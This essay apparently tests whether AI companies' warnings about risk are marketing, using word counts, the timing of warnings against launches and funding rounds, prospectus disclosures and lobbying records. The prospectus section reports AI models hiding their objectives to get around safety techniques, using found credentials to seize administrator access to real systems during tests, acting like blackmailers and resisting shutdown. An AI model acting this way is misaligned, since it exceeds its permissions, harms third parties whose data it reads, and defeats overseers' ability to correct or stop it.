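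A bigger problem is that a word count doesn't measure what a sentence means. In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, and Claude Mythos is unusually good at finding such flaws. Some of Anthropic's 128 mentions of "vulnerability" may therefore describe the product's abilities or give routine security news. Without that word, Anthropic still has more than 7 times as many mentions as OpenAI, with 457 for "risk" and "safeguard" combined against OpenAI's 63.

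A company that announces new safeguards is usually trying to reassure people, so counting "safeguard" as risk language can mislead. OpenAI mentioned safeguards slightly more often than risk, while Anthropic mentioned risk almost three times as often as safeguards. This is only weak evidence that the companies differ in tone as well as in quantity, because "the risk is low" and "the risk of extinction" count equally, and a company that opposes regulation has to use the word "risk" as often as one that wants it.

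The mix of texts could also explain part of the gap. A company that publishes more safety research will use more risk language. Chief executives also differ in how they write. Shortly before the export controls, Amodei published a long essay warning of danger to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security, and one such essay can add dozens of mentions to the count.

If the eightfold gap is real, it counts against the broadest version of the hype hypothesis, in which warnings are profitable for any frontier lab. The two companies sell similar products, compete for many of the same customers and have raised money from similar investors, so we would expect both to issue warnings if that version were true. A critic could still argue for a narrower version, in which Anthropic has made safety its brand and profits from warnings in a way that OpenAI does not. Altman, whose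 company competes with Anthropic, seems to hold something like this view. According to Digital Today, he mocked the marketing of Mythos in April, comparing it to telling people that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them.

But we would also expect such a gap if the people most worried about AI had gone to work at Anthropic, or if OpenAI's leaders were just as worried but had decided that saying so was bad for business. The gap is about as probable under either explanation as under the critic's narrower one, so the count gives us little reason to prefer any of the three.

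### Ten years of OpenAI's web articles

Following one company over time keeps differences between companies from affecting the counts. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from the news and research pages of OpenAI's website, dating from December 2015 to July 2025. They grouped related forms of a word, such as "safe", "safety" and "safely", and counted each group by year.

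| Word group | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so its use of risk language rose sharply just as it acquired a mass-market product. This is roughly what we would expect if the hype hypothesis were true. But these are raw counts, and a company with more products to announce also publishes more. Each new product needs an explanation of its risks and what the company has done about them. We would need rates per 1,000 words to know whether OpenAI's articles became denser in risk language or only more numerous.

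Mentions of risk appear to halve between 2024 and 2025 largely because the 2025 articles, in the last column, cover only about seven months. At the same pace, the full year would have reached about 340 mentions, 12 percent fewer than in 2024.

The study also shows how the meaning of a counted word can change over time. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, more often than in any later year, because OpenAI was publishing a lot of research on reinforcement learning, a method of training software by trial and error. In that field, a policy is the rule by which the software chooses its next action. By 2023 the word mostly concerned usage rules and governance. Similarly, some of the "safety" mentions in 2019 came from Safety Gym, a software platform for experiments. Wilfley and colleagues caught these cases because they examined the phrases in which the words occurred. A researcher who looked only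 at the totals could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had become less interested in politics.

The choice of texts also matters a great deal when comparing these counts with the Financial Times figures. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI used "risk" about 28 times a month in early 2025. The Financial Times found 30 uses in nearly six months of 2026, or about 5 a month. Much of the difference more likely comes from what each study collected than from OpenAI cutting its talk of risk by four-fifths within a year. Wilfley and colleagues included everything in the news and research sections, including technical posts that routinely discuss risk.

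Wilfley and colleagues argue that OpenAI absorbed ethics into the language of safety and alignment, which encouraged investors, partners and technical staff to support the company. Investors may well prefer that language, but a count of OpenAI's own articles can't show that they do. Their comparison of audiences is more useful. Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 17 percent of the research publications they reviewed and in under 4 percent of the web articles, so OpenAI used a different vocabulary for academics than for the public. Comparing warnings of catastrophe in the same way would give better evidence of motive than any yearly total, because a company that warns for profit should warn most when addressing people it can sell to.

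### What a fall in risk language could mean

If a count showed that a lab's rate of risk language had halved since 2023, the familiar explanations would be that warnings now put off corporate buyers or that sincere leaders are under pressure to keep quiet. Another possibility is that the leaders have learned more about their models and become less worried.

It is also possible that the company did not cut back on warnings. If it published 1,000 mentions of risk in 100,000 words in 2023, its rate was 10 per 1,000 words. If it later published the same number of mentions but added 100,000 words about new features and office openings, the rate fell to 5. Growing companies publish a lot about new features, so a falling rate is close to what we should expect from a successful lab, whatever its leaders believe.

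The vocabulary of risk also changes, so a word list written in 2023 to find mentions of extinction would miss much of what industry leaders said in 2026 about lost jobs and swarms of agents. Some warnings may also have moved from company blogs to long technical documents, which a study of blog posts would not count.

A researcher can easily rule out some of these explanations by reporting the number of mentions alongside the total word count, and by comparing blog posts only with other blog posts. The remaining explanations are changed incentives and changed beliefs. If warnings became rarer only in sales material, that would suggest changed incentives. Changed beliefs would be more likely if warnings became rarer everywhere at once, including in research papers that few customers read.

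### Reading instead of counting

Some researchers avoid the problems of word counts by reading fewer texts closely. In *What is Safety?*, a paper for CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "safety", and took the top 25 results. Two of them developed the coding scheme together, testing it on samples and discussing their differences, and one then coded the full set. Because every document came from a search for such words, the study can show how companies treat the subject of danger once they raise it, but not how much of their output concerns it.

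De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility for safety across themselves, users and governments, but left it vague who would answer for actual harm. The companies listed risks ranging from bias to bioweapons, and compared AI to nuclear power stations and aircraft. They asked for regulation but tried to limit it in the same documents. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to deal with AI's effects on society. De and colleagues conclude that this language strengthens the companies' authority over a technology that they alone seem qualified to manage.

 

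That conclusion concerns effects, and the same requests are consistent with opposite motives. A company would ask for narrow rules if it hoped to escape regulation, but also if it sincerely feared catastrophe and thought a clumsy law would discredit the whole effort, which is more or less the reason Anthropic gave. De and colleagues note that they read only public documents and that their interpretations do not generalise.

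In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied how chatbots became a craze. He read three kinds of material from November 2022 to August 2024: the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles. Using an interpretive method, he looked for recurring metaphors, stories and theatrical effects, and identified four that built the excitement. Companies presented chatbots as if they knew things. ChatGPT's landing page, for example, invited users to ask it anything. Journalists and users shared stories of uncanny behaviour, such as the Microsoft chatbot that urged a reporter to leave his wife. The press portrayed technology giants as fighting a battle. Finally, famous people announced either an apocalypse or a kind of salvation.

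Bareis found that the battle metaphor came more from the New York Times than from chief executives, and Google's Sundar Pichai told the newspaper that he sometimes worried when people talked about a race. A study of press coverage can therefore wrongly attribute to companies a tone that editors chose.

Bareis thinks the people who drive hype don't care whether what they say is true, which is how the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit, as distinct from lying. This adds a third possibility to the usual choice between sincere believers and cynical liars, and it may describe some executives well. But Bareis defines hype as opportunistically exaggerated and implausible, so calling a warning hype in his sense assumes that it is self-serving and probably wrong. His 17 figures also include Yoshua Bengio and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who were not selling chatbots.

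Indifference to truth is hard to detect in a single text, because careless and considered statements can use the same words. It should be easier to detect across a series of texts, because an indifferent speaker will revise a warning when the audience changes or there is something new to sell, whereas someone who cares whether it is true will revise it in response to evidence.

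## Comparing warnings with launches, fundraising and investor documents

Critics often point out that an AI company issued a warning the same week it launched a model or raised money. If the company warns in order to sell, its warnings should cluster around such dates. But the big labs launch models and raise money so often that a warning published on a random day could easily fall near a launch or funding round. To test the claim fairly, researchers first have to work out how many matches chance alone would produce.

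### Building a calendar

A researcher first needs a dated list of warnings. The online archive *What the people building frontier AI actually said*, from Frontier Voices, collects interviews, blog posts, testimony, tweets and podcasts by leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Readers can filter it by person, topic and date. It is a convenient starting point but hardly a neutral sample, since whoever runs it has picked statements for themed collections with titles like "Who Blinked First". The researcher should decide what counts as a warning before opening the archive, check each date against the original, and search the companies' own sites for anything missing.

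The next step is to list launches and funding events, some of which are hard to date. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reported on 16 September that OpenAI was discussing terms with private investors. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported the new funding on 6 November. The company was still seeking more on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Treating this as a single event in November gives one funding week, but counting every week in which OpenAI was seeking money covers most of the autumn, so almost any warning it issued that autumn would match.

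The number of days that count as "near" matters just as much. Suppose a company has a launch or funding event in 30 percent of weeks, scattered at random. If a warning must fall in the same week as an event, 30 percent of warnings will match by chance. If the week before and the week after also count, the chance of a match rises to 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. A critic who widens the window in this way would more than double the number of matches by chance alone.

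A few warnings don't belong on the list. For example, Anthropic published its account of the dangers of Claude Mythos as part of the launch, so that warning would coincide with a launch whatever the company's motives.

### Shuffling the dates

With both lists fixed, the researcher counts how many warnings match an event. In a permutation test, a computer then assigns the warnings new dates at random and counts the matches again, perhaps 10,000 times. If only 200 of the 10,000 random assignments produce at least as many matches as the real dates, chance would produce such a result about 2 percent of the time.

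A simple case needs no computer. Suppose 60 percent of weeks contain a launch or a funding event, and eight of a company's ten warnings fell in such weeks. That sounds damning. But if the company ignored the calendar, the chance of exactly k matches is

(number of ways to choose k warnings out of 10) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10 − k)

The chance of exactly eight matches is 45 × 0.0168 × 0.16, or 12.1 percent. The chance of nine is 4.0 percent and of ten 0.6 percent, so a company that chose its dates at random would get eight or more matches about 17 percent of the time. If events filled only 30 percent of weeks, eight or more matches would occur by chance about once in 600 tries, so the same result would be very hard to attribute to chance.

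Ten warnings are also too few to clear a company. Suppose it favours busy weeks, so that each warning has an 80 percent chance of landing in one. By the usual convention, a result counts as significant only if chance would produce it less than 5 percent of the time, which here means at least nine matches out of ten. The company would reach nine only 38 percent of the time, so the test would usually miss the pattern. With fifty warnings, 37 matches would be enough, and the test would detect the pattern about 89 percent of the time.

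If a company's events and warnings both become more frequent over time, the warnings can seem timed to the events even when they aren't. Suppose a company had events in 20 percent of weeks in 2023 and 80 percent of weeks in 2026, and issued two warnings in 2023 and eighteen in 2026. If it chose the warning dates at random within each year, we would expect about 15 of the 20 warnings to match (2 × 0.2 + 18 × 0.8 = 14.8). But if we shuffled the warnings across both years, we would expect only ten matches, and 15 or more would seem to have about a 2 percent chance of happening. The test should therefore shuffle dates only within the same year, or better, the same quarter.

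Warnings given on dates the company did not choose make a good comparison group. Congressional testimony is one example, because a committee sets the hearing date, whereas a chief executive decides when to publish an essay. If companies time their warnings to help sales, essays should cluster around commercial events and testimony should not. If both cluster equally, commercial events are so frequent that most dates fall near one.

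Warnings that cluster around funding rounds are stronger evidence of commercial motive than warnings that cluster around launches. At a launch, even a sincere company has new safety test results to discuss. But a company learns nothing about whether AI is dangerous from closing a funding round, so a sincere one would have no particular reason to issue a warning that week.

### Two weeks in June 2026

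Nobody appears to have run this test on the AI companies yet, so the argument relies on striking examples. One of the best is from June 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes the sequence of events, and Anthropic (2026) announced its own filing on the day.

| Date | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Anthropic closes a $65 billion funding round | Funding |
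| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially files to sell shares to the public | Funding |
| Week of 1 June | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself*, calling for a coordinated "slowdown or pause" | Warning |
| 8 June | Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, propose an international body with the power to slow AI development | Warning |
| 8 June | OpenAI confidentially files to sell shares to the public | Funding |
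| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model to date | Launch |
| 10 June | Amodei publishes *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calling for binding regulation | Warning |

The Next Web wrote that both companies released their most powerful models in this period, but it also reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in late April, which is outside the period. Even without GPT-5.5, the sequence is awkward for the companies. Neither replied when the site asked about the gap between their warnings and their launches.

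All three warnings fell in a week with a launch or a share filing. If 60 percent of weeks contain such an event, all three would do so by chance about 22 percent of the time. The evidence for a link is probably even weaker than this suggests, because the warnings were not independent. Two came from the same company within about ten days, and rival labs tend to respond to each other's proposals.

We also know about this fortnight because it looked bad. A year has 26 fortnights, and if each had an independent 10 percent chance of a similar cluster of events, at least one cluster would occur in 94 percent of years. Journalists would write about the fortnights with clusters and ignore the uneventful ones.

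OpenAI's two events on 8 June are harder to explain as coincidence, because a company makes its first filing to go public only once, and Altman and Pachocki published their plan the same day. They may well have intended the timing, but their reason is still unclear. A proposal for slowing AI down might impress investors with the power of the technology. It might also serve as notice to future shareholders that the company would accept a slowdown, so that they could not later complain of surprise. The Next Web suggests that such papers may serve as "reputational insurance" in case things go wrong, which is a self-interested purpose but not a sales pitch.

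The timing fits the investment claim less well for Anthropic. The company had closed its $65 billion round before the warnings appeared, so they came too late to raise that money. They did precede its public share sale, but by five months.

The site also argues that companies risk nothing by calling for international coordination, while their launches and share filings show their real commitments. These calls aren't binding, but they do carry some risk for a company about to sell shares, because investors might hesitate if its chief executive wants governments to be able to slow down the company's product.

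### Softer forecasts of job losses

A prediction about timing also has to specify the kind of investor. *Altman and Amodei Walked Back the AI Jobs Apocalypse*, an article by Chen on an AI news site, argues that alarm helps a company raise private money but hurts it when it sells shares to the public. Venture capitalists and sovereign wealth funds already believe that AI will transform the economy, so the more jobs a founder says it will destroy, the easier it is to defend a high valuation. Pension funds and ordinary savers are warier, and if the shares later fall, their lawyers can quote the founder's most dramatic forecasts against the founder in court.

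This prediction differs from the one implied by the simple claim that warnings attract investment, and the other versions of the hype hypothesis imply still others.

| Explanation of the warnings | Before a private funding round | Before a public share sale | Around a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| They attract all investors | More | More | No change |
| They attract private investors but frighten public ones | More | Fewer | No change |
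| They advertise the product | No change | No change | More |
| They win helpful rules | No change, unless legislators are busy | No change, unless legislators are busy | No change |
| The company believes them, but its lawyers are cautious | No change | Fewer | More, as safety tests finish |

A fall in warnings before a public sale of shares would count against the simple investment claim, but it would be consistent with both Chen's explanation and the possibility that lawyers have told sincere people to be quiet. To distinguish between those two, a researcher would have to look at private funding rounds, where only Chen's cynical explanation predicts an increase in warnings.

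The evidence that the forecasts softened is thinner than the theory. Chen, responding to a Fortune report from late May 2026, contrasts Altman's remark in May 2024 that AI would eliminate "a huge number of current jobs" with his message two years later that it would create more jobs than it destroyed. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that up to half of entry-level office jobs might disappear within one to five years. According to Chen, Amodei then stopped using that figure, though neither he nor Altman withdrew his earlier forecast.

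Showing that someone has stopped saying something requires checking everything they said before and after, and a few weeks of silence may mean nothing. Chen's dates are also doubtful. He dates OpenAI's filing for its share sale to late May, four days before the Fortune report, but The Next Web dates it to 8 June, which would put Altman's change of tone before the filing. The mistake doesn't refute Chen's argument, because companies prepare such filings for months, but it does weaken it, because the argument depends on precise timing. In April, only a month before the change of tone, Parmy Olson had complained that Altman and his peers were using talk of job losses to sell AI.

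Altman had another reason to want calmer language that spring. In April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, then drove to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. Altman wrote the same day that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. In the same post he called fear about AI "justified" and said the world was witnessing perhaps the largest change to society ever. The post mixes alarm with reassurance, so a coder who counted it as softening would have to ignore the alarm. The columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, found the plea hollow because Altman had been sounding the alarm for a decade.

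A memo from the same month is better evidence about commercial motives, because its author was writing to colleagues. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and on the belief that a few elites should be in charge of AI. She added, "Our positive message will win over time." Dresser evidently did not think fear was the better pitch. She did treat it as Anthropic's pitch, but she was trying to rally her staff and was not a neutral judge of a competitor. Platformer quotes Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, calling her description a caricature.

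Chen also forecast that both labs would talk about productivity and new jobs until they had completed their share sales. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, did not follow that pattern. Two weeks after the forecast, he was calling for binding regulation because "the risks are clearly here". In September, with the confidential filing already submitted and the sale two months away, he warned that a swarm of agents might soon take over the internet. He still listed serious economic disruption among the dangers, though he may have dropped the figure of one half.

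OpenAI's behaviour is easier to reconcile with Chen's theory. Altman joined the September call for a slowdown just as his company postponed its IPO and sought private money. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) quotes him as saying that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". If he means it, he thinks a period of alarm about safety is a bad time to sell shares to the public, which counts against the view that warnings attract every kind of investor.

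But safety may not be the main reason for the delay. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported at the end of June that Altman was considering waiting until 2027 in the hope of a trillion-dollar valuation. That was more than two months before the September alarm, so the alarm cannot explain why the idea first came up. The September warnings, whatever Altman's reasons for joining them, also did not bring in the money he was asking for. EconoTimes reported that by December OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

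### Why companies tell investors so much about risk

Executives can choose what to discuss in a speech, but the law requires some disclosures to investors, and anyone who reads investor documents for evidence of motive has to allow for that. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* that a company listed in the United States must describe its most significant risks every year, and that a false or incomplete account can lead to regulatory action, private lawsuits or even criminal charges. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, took 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2024 financial year.

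Omitting a risk can lead to a lawsuit, while listing one that never occurs does little harm, so lawyers list nearly everything. The same law discourages boasting, and the regulator has fined companies for misleading claims about their AI, a practice it calls "AI-washing". A company drafting a prospectus therefore has more reason to be careful about both danger and capability than an executive speaking on a podcast.

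Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched for mentions of AI in more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies filed for 2020 to 2024. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4 percent to 43 percent, while the share that mentioned it when describing their business rose from 12 percent to nearly 25 percent. By 2024, about a quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it in their business description. Most of these companies had no AI to sell, so lawyers, regulators and imitation must account for much of the growth in such warnings.

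The researchers then read the AI passages of 50 companies closely. Ten were the largest American technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Twenty were chosen at random, and the last twenty had mentioned AI as a risk for the first time in 2024 without describing it as part of their business. Two people labelled each sentence independently, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.60 to 0.82 across the four main categories.

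| Average number of sentences per filing | Legal risks | Competitive risks | Risks to reputation | Risks to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 2 | 8 |
| All 50 companies | 11 | 8 | 2 | 5 |

The companies wrote mostly about new regulations, lawsuits and falling behind competitors. When the technology companies mentioned harm to society, they tended to blame other people's misuse of AI. None of the 50 companies mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities or people losing their jobs to AI.

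Alphabet is absent from that last group, even though Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, had signed the extinction statement in 2023. This is some evidence against the idea that talk of catastrophe helps with investors, since Alphabet could have repeated the warning to shareholders but didn't. But an annual report covers risks to the company, and Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising. Its lawyers may also have preferred not to put in writing a danger that someone could later accuse it of ignoring. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think that fear of liability may keep companies from admitting to controversial effects of their AI, so the law can discourage warnings as well as encourage them.

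### The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted risk factors on 93 of its 335 pages, or 28 percent. SpaceX, which owns the AI company behind the Grok chatbot, had devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its filing to risk factors, or about 15 percent.

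Word counts are also weak evidence that a company is unusually frightened or theatrical, because the length of risk disclosures mostly reflects modern legal habits. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares Anthropic's 69,800 words of risk factors with 15,600 in Meta's filing, a ratio of 4.5. But the second-highest count in the same comparison was 50,400 words, from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not accused of endangering the world.

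The contents of Anthropic's risk factors are more unusual. The company tells investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, notes that the company admits this worry exists "within our organization". Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure whether they are behaving as intended. It doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident.

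Some warnings describe past events. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. One model found a password, used it to take administrator control, collected more credentials and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist being shut down.

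These disclosures should barely change our view of Anthropic's motives. The law requires a company that knows about such incidents to disclose them, so a cynical Anthropic would be about as likely to do so as a sincere one. The disclosures are still hard to read as advertising, because admitting to a break-in invites questions from customers, regulators and the owners of the systems, while a company can exaggerate a vague future danger with little risk.

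The language about existential risk is difficult to dismiss as boilerplate, because other companies under the same law have left it out. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes. Still, Anthropic had a legal reason to include it that Alphabet lacked. Its chief executive had often said on podcasts that things could go very badly wrong, and leaving this out of the prospectus would have exposed the company to lawsuits.

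Some readers found the filing alarming, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger of extinction is serious, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". He thinks it does this because it wants a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Both readings can be right, because the filing is extreme compared with other companies' filings but mild compared with Amodei's essays.

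Amodei's essays are the better comparison for the investment claim. If Anthropic thought danger attracted investors, we would expect it to emphasize danger most when asking them for $80 billion, but it seems to have emphasized it less. Mowshowitz also says the core business plan is "closing the loop", or having Anthropic's AI increasingly build its own successors, and he reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it does this. In September, Amodei had given AI's growing role in building AI as a reason to slow down. He could consistently hold that everyone should slow down and that Anthropic must keep up until they do. But investors heard about the process largely as a plan for staying ahead, when the public had heard about it mainly as a hazard.

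*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) criticizes the filing for saying little about the risks to everyone else. That is partly because the law requires a company to explain how a risk could hurt its business. Anthropic therefore repeatedly ends its descriptions of harms by saying that they could "adversely affect our business", which sounds callous in a sentence about rogue AI.

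### What the companies say to investors by choice

The voluntary parts of an investor document are a better guide to what a company thinks will sell than the parts required by law. Anthropic's prospectus includes a letter from its founders to prospective shareholders. "To build AI is to harness cognition itself," they wrote, adding that anything so powerful could do harm as well as good. They said they had founded the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay concludes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is, in some ways, Anthropic's "main selling point".

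Her conclusion supports the narrower version of the hype hypothesis, in which Anthropic profits from being the careful company in a dangerous field. That pitch works only if customers and investors believe the field is dangerous, but they don't have to find Anthropic's own products frightening. If Anthropic were using this pitch, it would want to sound worried about AI in general but reassuring about Claude.

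The video that Anthropic showed investors before the sale gave more weight to the benefits. Amodei said in it that if the company did things right, "we can create an age of miracles", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said that Anthropic had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke at a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The details Estrada reports from her talk are about growing revenue from business customers and new products for chip designers, scientists and banks.

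Earlier documents follow the same pattern. In the spring of 2023, TechCrunch obtained an Anthropic deck for raising private money. In the passages the site published, the company made claims about power and market position. It described a planned model ten times more capable than the best then available and said such models could begin to automate large portions of the economy. It also said the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Amodei signed the extinction statement within weeks of that report, so he was warning the public of catastrophe at about the time his company was telling investors that the leading developers might become impossible to catch.

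If critics are right that warnings of catastrophe attract venture capitalists, a company should include them in its pitch deck, where it puts its most attractive claims. The quoted slides don't mention danger, which is evidence against the critics' view. It isn't conclusive, because reporters choose which slides to quote and investors may already have known about the warnings from the news.

OpenAI's terms for investors come closer to what critics describe. For several years, its website told investors to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most human work. OpenAI also warned that they could lose their whole investment and that its mission came before profit. Taken literally, these warnings were a reason not to invest, but they also implied that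 the company might build something powerful enough to make money obsolete. The notice warned about financial returns and made an extraordinary claim about capability, but it did not use the possibility that AI might kill people to attract investment.

### Once the shares trade

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 under the symbol ANT. The company sold them at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private and expects to list in the first half of 2027.

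The company that talks more about danger sold its shares above the planned price, while the one that talks less struggled to fill a private funding round in the same autumn. This is consistent with warnings attracting money, but it compares only two companies, and they differed in ways that investors care about more. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. The share sale shows at least that 93 pages of risks did not deter buyers from investing in a profitable business growing that fast.

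The listing makes Anthropic's future warnings more informative. Researchers can use the daily share price to measure how investors react to each one, and shareholders can now sue Amodei if he misleads them or sell if his warnings frighten them. Chen expects the reassuring tone to last at least until early investors are free to sell their shares. If Amodei keeps publishing essays like September's through that period, Chen's explanation will have failed a second time. If he stops, researchers can check whether the warnings have also stopped in documents that shareholders seldom read, such as Anthropic's technical reports.

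## Comparing public testimony with lobbying and with the rules requested

Legislators are expected to act on warnings they believe, and the executives who testify to them usually suggest how. These warnings are easier to test than most because any resulting law would impose costs on particular companies, and outsiders can work out which ones.

### Truckers, bootleggers and Baptists

The accusation of regulatory capture draws mostly on the work of the economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries generally get the regulation they want, and that an industry with enough political power will use that power to keep out newcomers. Each company has a great deal at stake in its industry's rules, while each voter loses too little from a bad rule to bother fighting it.

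Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. Their official purpose was to protect roads, but he found that states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned a lot of them, and where rail freight usually travelled too far for trucks to compete. The quality of the roads mattered too, so the official purpose was part of the explanation.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how rules that serve private interests can also attract sincere supporters. Baptists publicly argued for a ban on Sunday liquor sales on moral grounds. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors one day a week. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), casting chief executives who ask for regulation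 as the bootleggers. His firm invests in start-ups that such regulation might burden, so he also had a financial interest in the debate.

In Yandle's story, the Baptists and the bootleggers are different people, but an AI executive could have both groups' motives at once. Both groups want the same law, so we can't infer someone's motive from their support for it. They would disagree about the details, though. A Baptist would also want the police to smash the bootlegger's still, and would keep supporting the ban after it stopped making anyone money.

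### Working out who pays

To test the claim, a researcher can compare what a company says in public with what it asks for in private, work out who would bear the cost of the rules it requests, and see how it responds when a binding bill appears. Federal lobbying disclosures are of limited help because they list the bills a company lobbied on and the money it spent, but not which side it took. Letters to legislators and leaked drafts are more useful.

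Regulation often hurts small companies more because many of its costs are fixed. Suppose a rule costs every AI developer $10 million a year in testing and paperwork. A lab with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.05 percent of it, while a rival with $200 million would pay 5 percent. If the rule exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the rival pays nothing, and a company just above the threshold bears the largest relative cost, about 2 percent of revenue. The exemption protects start-ups, but the rule can still burden a company that is about to become a serious competitor.

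Open-weight developers need separate treatment because a rule that is only inconvenient for Anthropic or OpenAI may be impossible for them to follow. They publish a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that anyone can run or modify it. They can't recall those copies, so they can't withdraw a dangerous model or add safeguards later, as a company that keeps its weights private can.

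### OpenAI's changing view of licences

On 16 May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI models above some threshold of capability and could revoke those licences. He also said the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects, which is some evidence that he was not trying to keep out newcomers. Licensing could still favour OpenAI, because any rival that reached the threshold would need a licence, and OpenAI already had lawyers, testing staff and the senators' attention.

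In private, OpenAI had asked for less regulation. TIME's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) revealed that the company had sent European officials a paper in September 2022 in which it argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves "high risk", a label that brings strict duties under the EU's AI Act. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He soon said the company had no plans to leave.

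The two positions can be reconciled, because Altman wanted licences for powerful future models, while the Act threatened products that OpenAI was already selling. We would expect this combination from a company that wanted to look responsible about the future while escaping regulation in the present. But we would also expect it from someone who feared only future models, so it is modest evidence for the hype hypothesis.

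The next change in position is harder to explain by concern about danger alone. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks. In March 2025 it asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws. On 8 May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. Models had become far more capable between the 2023 and 2025 hearings, so someone who wanted licences for models above a capability threshold in 2023 should, if anything, have wanted them more in 2025.

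Altman may have decided that losing to China was the greater danger, or that models were safer than he had feared. A new administration that disliked regulation had also taken office, and OpenAI had more products that slow approvals could delay. By June 2026 he was proposing an international body with the power to slow AI development. These reversals are fairly strong evidence that his requests depended on more than the danger of the models, but they don't show that he made the first request for profit.

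### Anthropic and the state bills

Anthropic's record is more consistent, though it has tended to like bills better once they became cheaper to obey.

SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them. In July 2024 Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency and to limit the state's power to act before a catastrophe happened. The legislators made many of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

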